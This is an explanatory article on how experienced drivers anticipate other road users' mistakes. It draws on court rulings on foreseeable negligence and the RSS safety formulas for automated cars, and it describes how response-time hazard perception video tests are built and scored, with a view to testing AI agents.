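# Can AI agents anticipate other people's mistakes the way expert drivers do?

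## What experienced drivers anticipate, and why it is measured

Hazard perception is the skill of noticing and anticipating dangerous situations on the road in time to avoid them. Psychologists have studied it since the 1960s, and several countries now test it before they let a learner drive alone. Suppose a driver is travelling at 50 km/h on a main road in a town, and a car is waiting ahead at the mouth of a side road. The waiting driver is watching for a gap in traffic from the other direction and has not yet looked towards the main-road driver. Nothing has gone wrong, and the main-road driver has priority. An experienced driver will often ease off the accelerator anyway, because people sometimes pull out without looking. A beginner is more likely to keep the same speed and brake once the car moves.

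At 50 km/h a car travels 13.9 metres per second, so responding one second earlier saves about 14 metres. Hard braking on a dry road slows a car by roughly 7 metres per second every second, so stopping from 50 km/h takes about 14 metres (13.9² ÷ (2 × 7) = 13.8). A driver who starts braking 14 metres short of the waiting car's path just stops in time, while one who starts a second later arrives there still doing 50. Easing off helps even before any braking. A car that has already slowed to 40 km/h needs about 20 metres to stop, including one second of reaction time, against about 28 metres from 50. *Traffic perception and hazard avoidance* (2017), a report by Bredow, Brünken and colleagues from Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute, does a similar calculation for a residential street. At 30 km/h a car covers eight or nine metres in the second or so that a driver takes to react, so even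 fractions of a second matter.

### Hazards and the signs that come before them

A developing hazard is an event that will require the driver to slow, stop or steer to avoid a collision. The British government's page for learners, *Hazard perception test*, gives the example of a parked car. The car is not a developing hazard while it does nothing, since nobody has to respond to it, but it becomes one when its indicator starts to flash. The Northern Irish equivalent, nidirect's *Preparing for the theory test*, describes the flash as the point where a potential hazard turns into a developing one. The car at the side road also starts out as a potential hazard. A driver passes dozens of such cars in a day, and most of them stay where they are.

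The driver's turned head sets this one apart. It is a precursor, a visible sign that comes before a hazard and lets a skilled observer predict it. Some precursors are clearer than others. In *Hazard prediction discriminates between novice and experienced drivers* (2016), the psychologist David Crundall describes a pedestrian pushing a bicycle along the pavement, who at first is one pedestrian among many. Then a zebra crossing comes into view, she looks back over one shoulder, and finally she clearly turns towards the crossing. A driver who recognises the backward look as a clue can predict what she will do earlier than one who waits for her to change path.

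Drivers can anticipate a hazard only if there are precursors, cues that let them see it coming. A hazard perception study in Singapore found no advantage for experienced drivers. *Adapting hazard perception testing to the Czech driving context* (Ventsislavova, Sucha and colleagues, 2026) points out that the study's clips lacked these cues, so the experienced drivers probably had no way to use their experience.

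Hazard onset is the first moment an observer can see the impending conflict itself. At the side road, this is when the waiting car begins to roll. Before then, the main-road driver can only predict the conflict. Researchers' definitions of onset differ slightly. Ventsislavova and colleagues place it at the moment when a driver has enough visual information to recognise the emerging hazard and respond to it, which could be slightly before the car moves if the cue is strong enough. The definition affects scores because test designers usually start timing at or near onset.

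Bredow and colleagues object to the term "hazard perception". They think it suggests that hazards are inherently dangerous objects, when most arise from what several road users, including the observer, do at the same time. The waiting car, for example, would be no danger on an empty road. They also argue that learners should aim to act before a hazard exists, and that the term draws attention to a later stage. Their criticism is fair, but the term is still in use.

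### Perceiving, understanding, projecting

Many researchers connect hazard perception to situation awareness, a concept that the engineer Mica Endsley set out in 1995 for people who control fast-changing systems, such as pilots. It has three levels. The first is perceiving the relevant elements of the scene, such as a stationary car at the mouth of a side road with its driver's head turned away. The second is understanding what they mean together, which here is that the driver wants to join the main road and does not know that anyone is coming. The third is projecting the scene a few seconds ahead, when the car pulls out. Each level depends on the one below it, so a driver who never saw the turned head has no particular reason to expect the car to move.

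Experience already matters at the first level, because nobody can look at everything. Bredow and colleagues note that the eye sees fine detail in only one or two degrees of its field and fixes on one to three points per second. At 50 km/h, that is one look every 5 to 14 metres. Some things draw the eye through colour or movement, but drivers have to know where to look for the rest. They learn this from earlier drives. After a near miss with an inattentive pedestrian, for instance, a driver may watch pedestrians more closely. Ventsislavova's *Evaluating Hazard Perception and Prediction Across Different Countries* describes experienced drivers as monitoring the most likely sources of danger and updating their expectations as precursors change. If one of those sources becomes a hazard, they are already looking at it.

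Endsley distinguished situation awareness from the decisions that follow it. A driver can foresee that the car will pull out and still choose badly or do nothing. Crundall cites a 2000 review that found too little evidence to build a coherent theory of situation awareness, and a later count of more than 30 methods for measuring it. He uses one of those methods without committing to Endsley's theory, which seems sensible. The three levels are useful for describing what a test covers, whether or not the mind works through them in order.

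### Eight component skills

*Development and trial of an item set for testing traffic perception and hazard avoidance* (Dreßler and colleagues, 2017) gives a finer division, with eight components. *Literature Review on Hazard Perception Tests* (Raftery and Wundersitz, 2026), written for the Australian and New Zealand road agencies, adopts the same list. The list below applies the components to the side road.

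| Component | At the side road |
| --- | --- |
| Observation | Scanning the road, its edges and the mirrors |
| Localisation | Placing the waiting car: how far ahead, on which side, how near the line |
| Identification | Recognising a car about to join, with a driver who is facing away |
| Assessment of the hazard | Judging how likely the car is to pull out, and how serious a collision would be |
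| Assessment of one's own abilities | Judging whether one could still stop or steer round it |
| Assessment of risk | Comparing the danger with the amount one is willing to accept |
| Decision | Choosing to ease off, brake or carry on |
| Action | Lifting the foot, braking, steering |

Bredow and colleagues derived these components from a comparison of four earlier models of how drivers deal with hazards. They found no validation of three of the models, and only the fourth, by Grayson and colleagues (2003), had much empirical support. Grayson and colleagues gave 404 people a set of computer tests, then watched 100 of them drive a 16-kilometre route in their own cars. Those who did better on the hazard perception test tended to drive more slowly, and observers rated their driving as more foresighted. The list is therefore best read as an inventory of what the task demands. It does not establish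 that drivers go through eight separate stages, and Bredow and colleagues expect several of the processes to run at once.

The inventory is useful when a driver fails to respond, because different causes can look the same from outside. A driver who approaches the side road without slowing down may have noticed the car too late, misjudged the distance, been overconfident about stopping in time, or been willing to take the chance. Raftery and Wundersitz assign the first three components to detecting a hazard and the next four to appraising it, and they warn that both groups can affect when a person responds in a test. A late response may therefore come from a driver who saw the hazard in time but was not worried by it.

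Being good at one part of safe driving doesn't imply being good at the rest. Bredow and colleagues cite a 1997 analysis by McKenna and Horswill of four video tests, which covered following distance, overtaking, gaps in crossing and oncoming traffic, and hazard anticipation. The scores reflected independent factors, so a single score for "hazard awareness" could hide differences in how well a driver does on each part.

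### How the tests entered licensing

Crundall traces Britain's hazard perception test to research from the 1960s and 1970s, which began with the hypothesis that safer drivers spot hazards earlier and so respond sooner. Britain made the test part of driver licensing in 2002. Candidates watch clips showing the driver's view and respond when they see a developing hazard, earning more points for earlier responses. In January 2015, computer-generated clips replaced the filmed ones. *Hazard perception clips get a modern makeover*, the government's notice of the change, explains that the new clips show the same situations with sharper pictures and newer cars.

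Queensland introduced its hazard perception test in 2008. According to *How useful is hazard perception as part of driver training*, a page by the Dutch road safety institute SWOV, those who passed could drive without restrictions, while those who failed could not carry friends or drive after dark for another year. Raftery and Wundersitz report that Australian jurisdictions with a test now require learners to pass it before driving alone. They think this is about the right time. In two studies, people who had never driven did worse than novices, so a test before the first lesson would measure a skill that learners had not yet had a chance to practise. The Netherlands also uses a test, and the European Transport Safety Council has recommended hazard perception training or testing for every European licensing system, though most European countries still have neither.

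Anticipation is measured mainly because new drivers crash more. Bredow and colleagues report that the risk of an accident is higher at the start of solo driving than at any later point. Beginners learn to handle the vehicle quickly, so poor car control is not the main suspected cause. Drawing on a 1999 review by Deery, the same report says that beginners concentrate on a shorter stretch of road, check their mirrors infrequently, fix their gaze more on stationary objects, notice hazards later and rate their own skill too highly. Licensing authorities had traditionally examined vehicle handling, and the new tests shifted some of the weight to perception and judgement. The authorities also hoped that learners and instructors would practise whatever the test contained.

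The other reason is that the skill grows slowly with experience. Mark Horswill writes in *Hazard Perception in Driving* (2016) that it appears to take decades of driving to acquire, and Ventsislavova and colleagues cite evidence that performance peaks at around the age of fifty-five. This may be partly because drivers' mistakes rarely lead to crashes. The average driver crashes about once in ten years, according to the University of Queensland's *Perception at the wheel*, so someone who never slows down at side roads will nearly always get away with it. A test, or training built on the same clips, can present many hazards in an hour.

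Accident risk falls rapidly once people start driving alone, but hazard perception keeps improving for decades, so something else must account for part of the early drop in risk. Researchers have collected a fair amount of evidence on the separate question of whether better hazard perception scores mean fewer crashes.

### What "expert" means in this research

Most studies check a hazard perception test by comparing novices with "experienced" or "expert" drivers. These words usually refer to time on a licence, not advanced training, and the amount of time varies widely. In Crundall's first experiment, the experienced group had held a licence for 3.7 years on average and the novices for 2.1, and all of them were undergraduates. Ventsislavova and colleagues required at least three years with a licence and 2,000 kilometres of driving in the previous two years, but the experienced drivers who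 took their response-time test had held a licence for about 22 years on average. Those drivers were also 40 years old on average, against 18 for the novices, which makes it hard to separate the effects of age and experience. Only a few researchers recruit police officers, driving instructors or examiners as experts.

Longer experience can even go with slower responses to hazards. *Motorcycling experience and hazard perception* compared 61 riders on clips filmed from a motorcycle. Riders who had completed an advanced course responded fastest, and experienced riders without that training responded slowest, behind the novices. The study is small and covers only motorcyclists, and the experienced riders may have been slow more because they felt confident than because they failed to see the hazard. Still, matching the experienced group's score means matching typical licence holders, some of whom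 have had bad habits for a long time.

### From drivers to AI systems

Two kinds of AI system, vision-language models and agents, could face the same tests. A vision-language model takes images or video together with text and answers in text, so it can watch a clip of the side road and state what it expects the waiting car to do. An agent takes actions in a physical or digital environment rather than only answering questions. The software that drives an automated car is an agent, and it has to respond to the waiting car by slowing down.

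Tests made for people are an attractive way to check whether an AI system expects others to err, because they target anticipation directly and come with decades of human results for comparison. But an AI model's score is harder to interpret, because much of what a human score means depends on facts about humans. The person who watches the clip later drives with the same eyes and habits, and researchers can compare that person's score with years of driving and with crashes. We can't assume the same connection for an AI model. A model might describe the inattentive driver correctly and share no components with the system that controls the car. Even if one system does both, Endsley's distinction applies to it as much as to a person, because foreseeing that the car will pull out doesn't guarantee that the system will ease off.

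## Deciding which mistakes by others are foreseeable

A test of anticipation needs a rule for which mistakes count. A mistake is foreseeable if people make it often enough, or signal it clearly enough, that a careful actor should be ready for it. For example, passing drivers should be ready for a driver waiting at a side road to pull out without looking, but nobody would call them careless for failing to prepare for him to get out and lie down in the road. The definition leaves open how often is often enough and what counts as a signal. Courts have argued about both questions for more than a century, and the engineers who program automated cars have had to answer them with numbers.

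### What a driver may take on trust

German courts start from the *Vertrauensgrundsatz*, or principle of trust. A road user who follows the rules may count on others not to endanger traffic by breaking them, as long as the visible situation gives no reason to think otherwise. Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH) applied the principle in *Schadensersatz nach unfallbedingter Kollision eines Fahrzeugs mit Fußgänger* (2023), a case about a man who ran across a Berlin bridge at night. He came from the driver's left, at 12 to 18 km/h by an expert's estimate, and the car hit him after he had crossed the centre line. The lower court thought the driver had no reason to react before the man crossed that line, since pedestrians can stop in the middle and let traffic pass.

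The BGH disagreed. A driver need not expect an adult to step out right in front of the car, or a pedestrian who has stopped in the middle of the road to set off again. But this man was still running, and the lower court had not found that he ever looked towards the car. If the driver had a clear view, which the BGH assumed for the appeal, he had to allow for the man carrying straight on. In hazard perception terms, the running and the missing glance were precursors.

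Eight months later, the BGH ruled on a mistake that came with no such sign in *Schadensersatzanspruch einer Autofahrerin nach Verkehrsunfall im Zusammenhang mit Kollision mit Müllcontainer* (2023). A woman was driving past a refuse truck at about 13 km/h, with at most half a metre to spare, on a street with a limit of 30 km/h. A refuse collector pushed a large container out from behind the truck, and her car hit it. Nobody proved that she had seen him as she approached. The BGH still held that she was driving too fast, because drivers cannot trust others to avoid violations that a conscientious driver has to expect, even if those violations are not yet visible. Refuse collectors concentrate on their work and have to do it quickly, so anyone passing should expect one of them to take a few steps into the road before checking for traffic.

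According to an expert, a driver doing just under 14 km/h could have avoided the collision by recognising the danger five metres away. The BGH expected the driver in this case to be able to stop for someone who appeared even closer. With a one-second reaction and braking at 7 metres per second squared, a car needs about 4.5 metres to stop from 13 km/h and 1.5 metres from 5 km/h. The earlier rulings cited by the court had generally required walking pace. The BGH agreed that drivers need not expect every kind of misconduct. It sent the case back for the lower court to divide the blame again.

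American courts, too, often start from the view that people may trust others to take care, and they state it more bluntly. *Reasonable Care in Tort Law*, a 1994 article by Barnes and McCool, cites more than a dozen rulings that people have no duty to anticipate the negligence of others. One of them, from the District of Columbia in 1980, closely resembles the side-road case. The court held that a driver on the main road could assume that traffic from the side street would stop. Yet in 1968 an Illinois court denied damages to a driver who had the right of way when another motorist pulled out without signalling or checking her mirror. The court said that even on a priority road, motorists must keep a lookout for vehicles entering improperly.

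Barnes and McCool conclude that the exceptions "swallow the rule". On their reading, courts require reasonable precautions against any negligence that a person knows, has reason to know or should know about. They are arguing for that reading and admit that the case law is inconsistent, but the jury instructions they quote from several states support it. Oregon's, for instance, lets people assume that others will obey the law until they know, or should know, otherwise.

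### When carelessness is common

The English courts considered pedestrians who cross against the lights in *London Passenger Transport Board v Upson*, which reached the House of Lords in the late 1940s. According to Pedestrian Law Scotland's *London Passenger Transport Board v Upson*, a vehicle standing at the crossing hid the pedestrian and an oncoming bus from each other. Commercial Motor's *Passing Comments* (1947) reported that the question at the appeal stage was whether a driver may assume that pedestrians will obey the signals. The Lords ruled against the bus operator, applying a specific regulation quoted in Commercial Motor's *L.T.E. Loses Lords Appeal on Crossings*. It required drivers to approach a crossing slowly enough to stop before it, unless they could see that nobody was on it.

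Lord Wright stressed that a claim for breaking such a regulation is separate from a claim for negligence, so the result doesn't settle how much carelessness a driver must expect elsewhere. On that question, Lord Uthwatt thought that drivers need not foresee every form of folly, but may not ignore the forms that experience shows are common. A case note on the law site Swarb, *London Passenger Transport Board v Upson*, includes a similar line from *Grant v Sun Shipping*, an earlier case about an injured dock worker, that a prudent man guards against others' negligence "when experience shows such negligence to be common".

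The Restatement (Second) of Torts, the American Law Institute's 1965 summary of the common law, lets people rely on others to act carefully in some situations but not in others. Under section 302A, an act can be negligent because it creates an unreasonable risk of harm through someone else's negligent or reckless conduct. The comments on section 302, reproduced in Recreation Law's *Restatement 2d of Torts, § 302* (2020), compare two motorists. A motorist on a highway may assume that oncoming cars will keep to their own side, because traffic could hardly flow otherwise. But a motorist approaching a railway crossing may not assume that a train will sound its whistle, even though the railway has a duty to sound it. The difference depends on more than how often each mistake happens, since looking along the track takes a few seconds and missing a train can be fatal.

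Judge Learned Hand put this kind of reasoning into an inequality in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Care requires a precaution when

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of an accident without it and L the loss if the accident happens. The case concerned a barge that sank after another company's tugboat crew had carelessly let it loose. Hand held the barge's owners partly responsible for having nobody aboard, because careless work was to be expected in a harbour so full of "haste and bustle". P therefore includes the chance that other people will be negligent.

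A precaution can be justified even when the probability of an accident (P) is low, if the burden of taking it (B) is very small. In *Davis v. Consolidated Rail* (1986), a railway inspector crawled under a train without putting out the flags that warn crews not to move it. The crew moved it without sounding the horn, which would have taken almost no effort. Judge Richard Posner wrote that people may have to take some care to protect the negligent, especially when negligence is likely or the care takes very little effort.

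The EU AI Act contains a related concept, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which means using an AI system in a way that does not fit its intended purpose, but that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. Providers of high-risk systems will have to assess the risks of such misuse as well as of normal use. The concept mainly concerns people who use the system, such as a driver who falls asleep because the lane-keeping software seems to be working well, rather than bystanders, such as a pedestrian who steps in front of the car. It also applies at the design stage, when the provider cannot watch a particular person for signs of a mistake and has to rely on what people commonly do.

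### Putting limits into software

A judge can decide what was reasonable after a crash, but a car's software needs its limits in advance. Britain's "careful and competent driver" standard for automated vehicles does not supply them. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formulas that express one interpretation of the duty of care. They do not aim for absolute safety, because a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway cannot guarantee that its neighbours won't swerve into it. They aim for a car that never causes a collision and that can compensate for reasonable mistakes by others.

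The simplest case is one car following another in a single lane. The follower has to stay far enough back to stop even if the car in front suddenly brakes hard. The minimum distance is

d = vt + ½at² + (v + at)² ÷ 2b − u² ÷ 2h

or zero if the result is negative. Here v is the follower's speed, u is the speed of the car in front, and t is the follower's response time. The formula allows for the follower accelerating at up to a during that time and then braking at b or harder, while the car in front brakes at no more than h. The first two terms give the distance that the follower covers before it starts to brake, and the third gives its braking distance. The last term subtracts the braking distance of the car in front, which doesn't stop on the spot either.

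Suppose both cars are doing 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues leave the other values to regulators, so take a response time of 1 second, an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared, braking of 4 for the follower and at most 7 for the car in front. Then

d = 13.9 + 1.0 + 31.6 − 13.8 = 32.7 metres.

A half-second response time would cut this distance to about 21 metres. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) contains a machine-checked proof that the model prevents collisions along the direction of travel.

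The proof depends on its assumptions. If the car in front brakes at 9 m/s² instead of 7, it stops 3.1 metres sooner than the formula allows for, and a follower that responds at the limits of the formula will hit it. Raising h, the hardest braking assumed for the car in front, gives more protection but requires a longer gap. With no limit on h, the formula assumes the car in front can stop instantly, so the last term disappears and the gap grows to 46.5 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that traffic could not flow normally under that setting.

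RSS has rules for other mistakes too. If a driver drifts sideways towards an RSS car and doesn't correct course, the car must brake or steer away, provided that this doesn't cause another collision. The car must not hit a vehicle stuck in the junction, even when its own light is green. It must also stop for a pedestrian who steps into the road without priority, if it still has room to do so.

RSS also excludes some mistakes from those a car must allow for. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian standing at a zebra crossing with a red light. The car may keep to its normal speed, and it is not responsible if the pedestrian steps out too late for it to stop. The regulation in *Upson* also let drivers carry on if they could see that the crossing was empty, but they had to be ready to stop if their view was blocked. RSS lets the car assume that a pedestrian hidden behind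 a parked car will not dash out, while the BGH requires drivers to assume roughly the opposite beside a working refuse truck. Engineers could narrow this gap by having the car assume that a hidden pedestrian may move faster, which would make it slow down, but someone would first have to decide where the car should be this cautious.

RSS also doesn't use most precursors. It works from positions, speeds, accelerations and priority, so the turned head at the side road does not affect its calculations. When another road user is already behaving improperly, it predicts their path by assuming their current acceleration will continue. A car could therefore satisfy RSS without any hazard perception in the psychologists' sense. But RSS is meant as a safety layer for extreme cases. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a separate driving policy that should rarely need it, and that policy could include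 anticipation.

IEEE 2846-2022, an industry standard, is more general. It lists the minimum assumptions about other road users' motion that a safety model for automated driving must consider. *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal, 2023) applies the standard's method. An engineer defines a scenario, identifies the motions involved, judges which matter for safety and sets limits on what others can reasonably be expected to do. For a car in front, one such limit would be its hardest braking, h in the RSS formula. The paper bases its limits on recordings of real traffic, although these may not include rare mistakes.

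*An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (2024) notes that the standard's assumptions concern only motion and that regulators or manufacturers need to refine them. According to *Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems* (2026), the standard includes no procedure for checking whether a vehicle conforms, does not prescribe how the vehicle should behave, and does not guarantee that two conforming vehicles will be safe around each other. It offers a common format for stating assumptions, but a test of anticipation would need another source for its list of mistakes.

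### Signs from people and signs from places

Psychologists classify hazards by the clue that helps an observer predict them. David Crundall and colleagues drew the main distinction in a 2012 paper, *Some hazards are more attractive than others*. In a behavioural prediction hazard, the person who will cause the problem is already visible, and the clue is what that person is doing. Examples are the driver with the turned head and the man running across the Berlin bridge. In an environmental prediction hazard, such as the refuse truck, the clue is part of the surroundings. Similarly, a parked van may hide a child who is about to step out, so the observer has to use the van to predict a child who isn't visible yet.

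Environmental hazards leave less time to react once they appear. Suppose a child steps out from behind a van 20 metres ahead. A car travelling at 50 km/h needs about 28 metres to stop, so even an alert driver will hit the child unless there is room to steer round. At 30 km/h, the car stops in about 13 metres. The driver therefore has to slow down on seeing the van, before the child is visible. This kind of hazard may also be harder for software that predicts the paths of detected objects, because it has not yet detected the child.

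The distinction closely matches the two BGH rulings. In the first, the driver lost the right to trust the pedestrian because of how the pedestrian behaved, and in the second because of the place. The court and the psychologists were working on different problems, so their agreement is some reason to think that a test should include both kinds of clue.

### Four ways to go wrong

It also helps to sort mistakes by what goes wrong for the person who makes them. The four rows below adapt a common distinction in research on human error, between unintended errors and deliberate rule-breaking.

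| Mistake | At the side road | Signs from the person | Signs from the place |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Failing to look | Pulls out without checking | Head turned away, running, no glance before stepping out | Parked vans, a working refuse truck, a bus at a stop |
| Misjudging | Sees the car but thinks there is time | Creeping forward, starting and stopping | Heavy traffic with few gaps, darkness, a bend |
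| Lapsing | Lets the car roll forward while reaching for a phone | Drifting within the lane, a forgotten indicator, late braking | A slow queue, a long monotonous road |
| Breaking a rule | Ignores the stop sign | Approaching without slowing down | A crossing where people often ignore the signal |

The signs are candidates for test clips, but a designer would still have to check that experienced drivers use them. Some events fit two rows, because a driver who runs a stop sign may have ignored it or never noticed it.

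Which response will help depends on the kind of mistake. A tap on the horn may be enough for a driver who hasn't looked, but it won't do much about one who has seen the car and decided to go. Eye contact has a similar limit, because a pedestrian can look straight at a car and still misjudge its speed. In a 1975 judgment, the BGH said that drivers may rely on a crossing pedestrian to wait only if they can be sure that the pedestrian has not only seen them but also adjusted to the traffic. In 2023 it left open whether that is always necessary.

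Someone who deliberately breaks a rule may give no sign of it that day but may have broken it many times before. The inspector in *Davis* examined railway cars three or four times a week, and he never put out the warning flags or asked anyone else to. A colleague who knew his habits could have predicted the omission without seeing him that morning. A short video clip can't easily show such habits.

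### The cost of trusting nobody

A driver or AI agent that prepared for every possible mistake by others would hardly move. Around 1950 an English judge, Mr Justice Humphreys, heard the case of a girl who got halfway over a light-controlled crossing, turned back and ran into a bus. He ruled in favour of London Transport. Commercial Motor reported him as saying that London traffic would have to stop if drivers had to wait until pedestrians they were not endangering had reached the pavement. Similarly, *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) describes it as "neither meaningful nor possible" for automated cars to avoid every situation in which others could cause a collision.

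Precursors let a driver be cautious without losing much time, because they show where caution is needed. In the side-road example, covering the last 50 metres at 40 km/h instead of 50 adds 0.9 seconds, a small delay to accept when the waiting driver is looking the other way. Suppose a car passes 60 side roads on a five-kilometre trip. If it slows to 20 km/h for 50 metres at every one, whatever the waiting drivers are doing, each slowdown adds 5.4 seconds, and a six-minute trip takes more than eleven minutes. If it slows to 40 km/h only at the ten junctions with a precursor, it loses nine seconds in all.

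Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warn that overly defensive driving confuses human drivers and blocks traffic. People may also take advantage of it, since pedestrians who learn that a car always yields have less reason to wait.

Some economists of law raise a related objection to any duty to expect negligence. They argue that if people may assume that others are careful, everyone has a reason to take their own share of care. A duty to guard against others' negligence would instead make careful people pay for precautions that someone else could take more cheaply. Barnes and McCool reply that the law already imposes such a duty whenever the negligence is reasonably foreseeable. In the refuse truck case, the BGH found both the driver and the refuse collector at fault, so a duty to expect a mistake need not excuse the person who makes it. This suggests that the objection matters less for a test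 than for a damages claim.

The two BGH rulings come closest to a rule that a test designer could use. A mistake counts as foreseeable if something visible points to it, or if it is typical of the place. *Davis* and the Restatement's railway crossing are reasons to lower the threshold when the harm would be grave and the precaution easy, as is usually the case near a school. Under this rule, the test should include the driver with the turned head as a hazard. It should also include a scene in which a driver at the same junction has stopped and is looking straight at the oncoming car, where the right response is usually to drive on.

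## Making and scoring a response-time video test

After deciding which mistakes count, a designer needs a way to score how well people anticipate them. The traditional method is the response-time test, used in British licensing, in which viewers score more for pressing a button earlier. The task is simple, but a badly made version mostly measures reaction speed. In *The development of hazard perception testing*, a history of the British test from the Transport Research Laboratory (TRL), Grayson and Sexton (2002) point out that reactions slow with age, while the ability to anticipate hazards should improve with experience. A test that rewarded fast reactions to sudden events would therefore favour a teenager over a driver of forty.

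In 2011, Wetton and colleagues set out five design principles to prevent this and other faults. Raftery and Wundersitz summarise them roughly as follows:

1. The test should measure hazard perception and nothing else.
2. It should separate people by that skill and not by reaction speed, so each clip needs enough cues for a skilled viewer to see the hazard coming.
3. The clips should show genuine driving situations, because staged ones may lack the precursors of real hazards.
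4. The instructions should define a hazard unambiguously and explain when to respond.
5. The scoring should identify inappropriate responses and catch people who try to cheat.

The principles can conflict. For example, real footage is the safest source of precursors, but a busy street gives viewers many things to react to, which makes their presses harder to interpret.

### Finding or making the clips

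Researchers who want genuine hazards usually mount a camera in a car and film ordinary driving. According to Raftery and Wundersitz, they may need hundreds of hours of footage to fill a test, and they can only use hazards that happened to occur. Scenes filmed at night or in bad weather may be unusable because the picture is too poor. TRL's film crew also met few hazards because their driver drove safely.

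The crew had more success with staged events. Trainers from the Driving Standards Agency helped for three days, and the crew filmed several takes of each event because its timing affects how well a clip works. They staged nothing with children because it would have been too risky, which left a notable gap in a test of anticipating other people's mistakes.

TRL wrote a "blueprint" for choosing among the results. A usable hazard had to turn into an actual conflict, and an experienced driver or trained novice had to be able to anticipate it by scanning ahead or to the side. Quick reactions alone could not be enough. The scene also had to be uncluttered enough to leave little doubt about what a viewer was responding to.

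Computer-generated clips remove most of the limits of filming. Designers can show a child running out or a country road at night, and they typically start from the kinds of crash that new drivers often have. But they have to add every precursor themselves, even those that real drivers provide naturally, such as turning their heads before pulling out. Helman, Weekley and Marino (2025), in *Validation of CGI hazard perception clips*, warn that the clues can also be too obvious or not obvious enough.

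Requiring genuine situations may be stricter than necessary. Moran, Bennett and Prabhakharan reviewed 49 studies in *Road user hazard perception tests* and found that staged footage separated groups of road users as well as unstaged footage did. However, the studies varied a lot and gave little detail about how researchers changed their scenes after trying them out.

### Setting the scoring window

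The scoring window is the stretch of a clip during which a press counts as detecting the hazard. It should open when a skilled viewer could first predict the hazard, and close when the hazard is obvious to anyone or a response would come too late. In an example from Helman and colleagues, an emergency vehicle approaches a narrow bridge from the other side. The window opens when the blue lights and the bridge are just visible, and closes when the vehicle is at the bridge and in the way. *Effects of Sleep Deprivation and Hazard Types on the Visual Search Patterns*, a study of taxi drivers, ended the window when braking or steering could no longer prevent a collision.

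Designers can find these moments by using expert judgement or by looking at when people press. The National Foundation for Educational Research (NFER), which developed an earlier set of British tests in the 1990s, recorded every press to within 40 milliseconds and counted the presses in each second of a clip. Where more than half the participants had pressed, the researchers checked the video, chose a starting point and divided the window into five equal bands. The windows lasted from one to seven seconds, with the shortest used for hazards that developed quickly.

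TRL later used the same method. In one clip, a cyclist comes out of a side road, disappears behind a van and reappears in the car's path. Presses clustered about 26 seconds into the clip, which confirmed that viewers were reacting to the cyclist. TRL also recorded when the cyclist first came into view, before the van hid him, because an observant viewer could respond from then on.

Bands also keep slow-developing hazards from dominating the score. A hazard that takes seven seconds to develop produces longer response times than one that takes one second, so it would have more influence on an average of raw times. With bands, every hazard counts for at most five points.

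Ventsislavova and Crundall point out in *The hazard prediction test* that there are no clear guidelines for where a window should start and end. Two teams could therefore set different windows for the same clip. Trial data make the choice less arbitrary, but they also tie the window to what typical viewers do, which is a drawback in a test meant to reward people who notice things sooner.

### Telling viewers what to look for

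Small changes in the wording of the instructions can change when people press. NFER told viewers that a hazard was anything a driver should "keep an eye on" in case an accident followed. TRL changed this to "a situation where a driver may have to brake or take avoiding action". *Effect of glaucoma on eye movement patterns and laboratory-based hazard detection ability* counted something as a hazard only if the viewer's own car would collide with someone else on the road unless it slowed or steered away.

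Under NFER's wording, a viewer could fairly press on first seeing the car waiting at the side road. Under TRL's wording, a better moment would be when the viewer sees the driver's turned head. A viewer in the glaucoma study who took its wording literally might wait until the car rolled forward. Raftery and Wundersitz add that a definition based on conflicts with other road users excludes sharp bends, fog and slippery surfaces, and possibly animals.

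The instructions also have to be short, because a public test with long instructions could end up measuring how well people read. One of TRL's early laboratory tests had more than 800 words of instructions, which would be unacceptable in a public test. In NFER's trials, people who had difficulty reading English scored lower, although Grayson and Sexton had no direct evidence that the instructions were the cause.

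### How the British test turns presses into points

Candidates in Britain watch 14 clips. Thirteen contain one developing hazard and one contains two. Each of the 15 hazards is worth up to five points, for a maximum of 75. According to *Hazard perception clips get a modern makeover*, learners need 44 points to pass and would-be driving instructors need 57. Only the first press inside a hazard's scoring window counts. Wrong presses don't lose points, but anyone who clicks continuously or in a pattern scores zero.

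Suppose the side-road clip has a five-second window that opens when the driver's turned head comes into view. Each of the five bands then lasts one second. A viewer who presses 1.4 seconds after the window opens is in the second band and earns 4 points. Researchers sometimes use a finer scale, the percentage of the window still left at the first press:

score = 100 × (5 − 1.4) ÷ 5 = 72

| First press after the window opens | Points | Percentage score |
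| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 seconds | 5 | 94 |
| 1.4 seconds | 4 | 72 |
| 1.9 seconds | 4 | 62 |
| 2.1 seconds | 3 | 58 |
| 4.8 seconds | 1 | 4 |
| No press in the window | 0 | 0 |

The points are a coarser measure than the percentages. Presses at 1.4 and 1.9 seconds earn the same number of points, while a press at 2.1 seconds earns one point fewer.

A candidate who earns 3 points on every hazard gets 45 and just passes. A candidate who earns 5 points on nine hazards and misses the other six gets the same score. Passing therefore doesn't mean that someone noticed all, or even nearly all, of the hazards.

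### Clicking on the hazard itself

A button press records when a viewer reacted but not what they reacted to, so the test that Queensland introduced in 2008 had people click on the traffic conflict with a mouse. About 7,000 drivers a month were taking it that year, according to the University of Queensland's *Computer program puts P1 drivers test* (2008).

Researchers still use this format. In *The effects of orally ingested Delta-9-Tetrahydrocannabinol on drivers' hazard perception*, Mieran, Hill and colleagues (2025) showed medicinal cannabis users clips of real traffic and asked them to click on the road user involved in each conflict as early as possible. The researchers put response times for all the clips on a common scale, then averaged them to get the score. Like the British bands, this adjustment stops slow hazards from dominating the score.

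Crundall notes that aiming at a hazard to click on it takes time, especially when the hazard is small, so viewers could respond more slowly to a distant cyclist than to a lorry for reasons unrelated to anticipation. Some researchers avoid this by stopping the clip when the viewer presses a button and only then asking them to point to the hazard.

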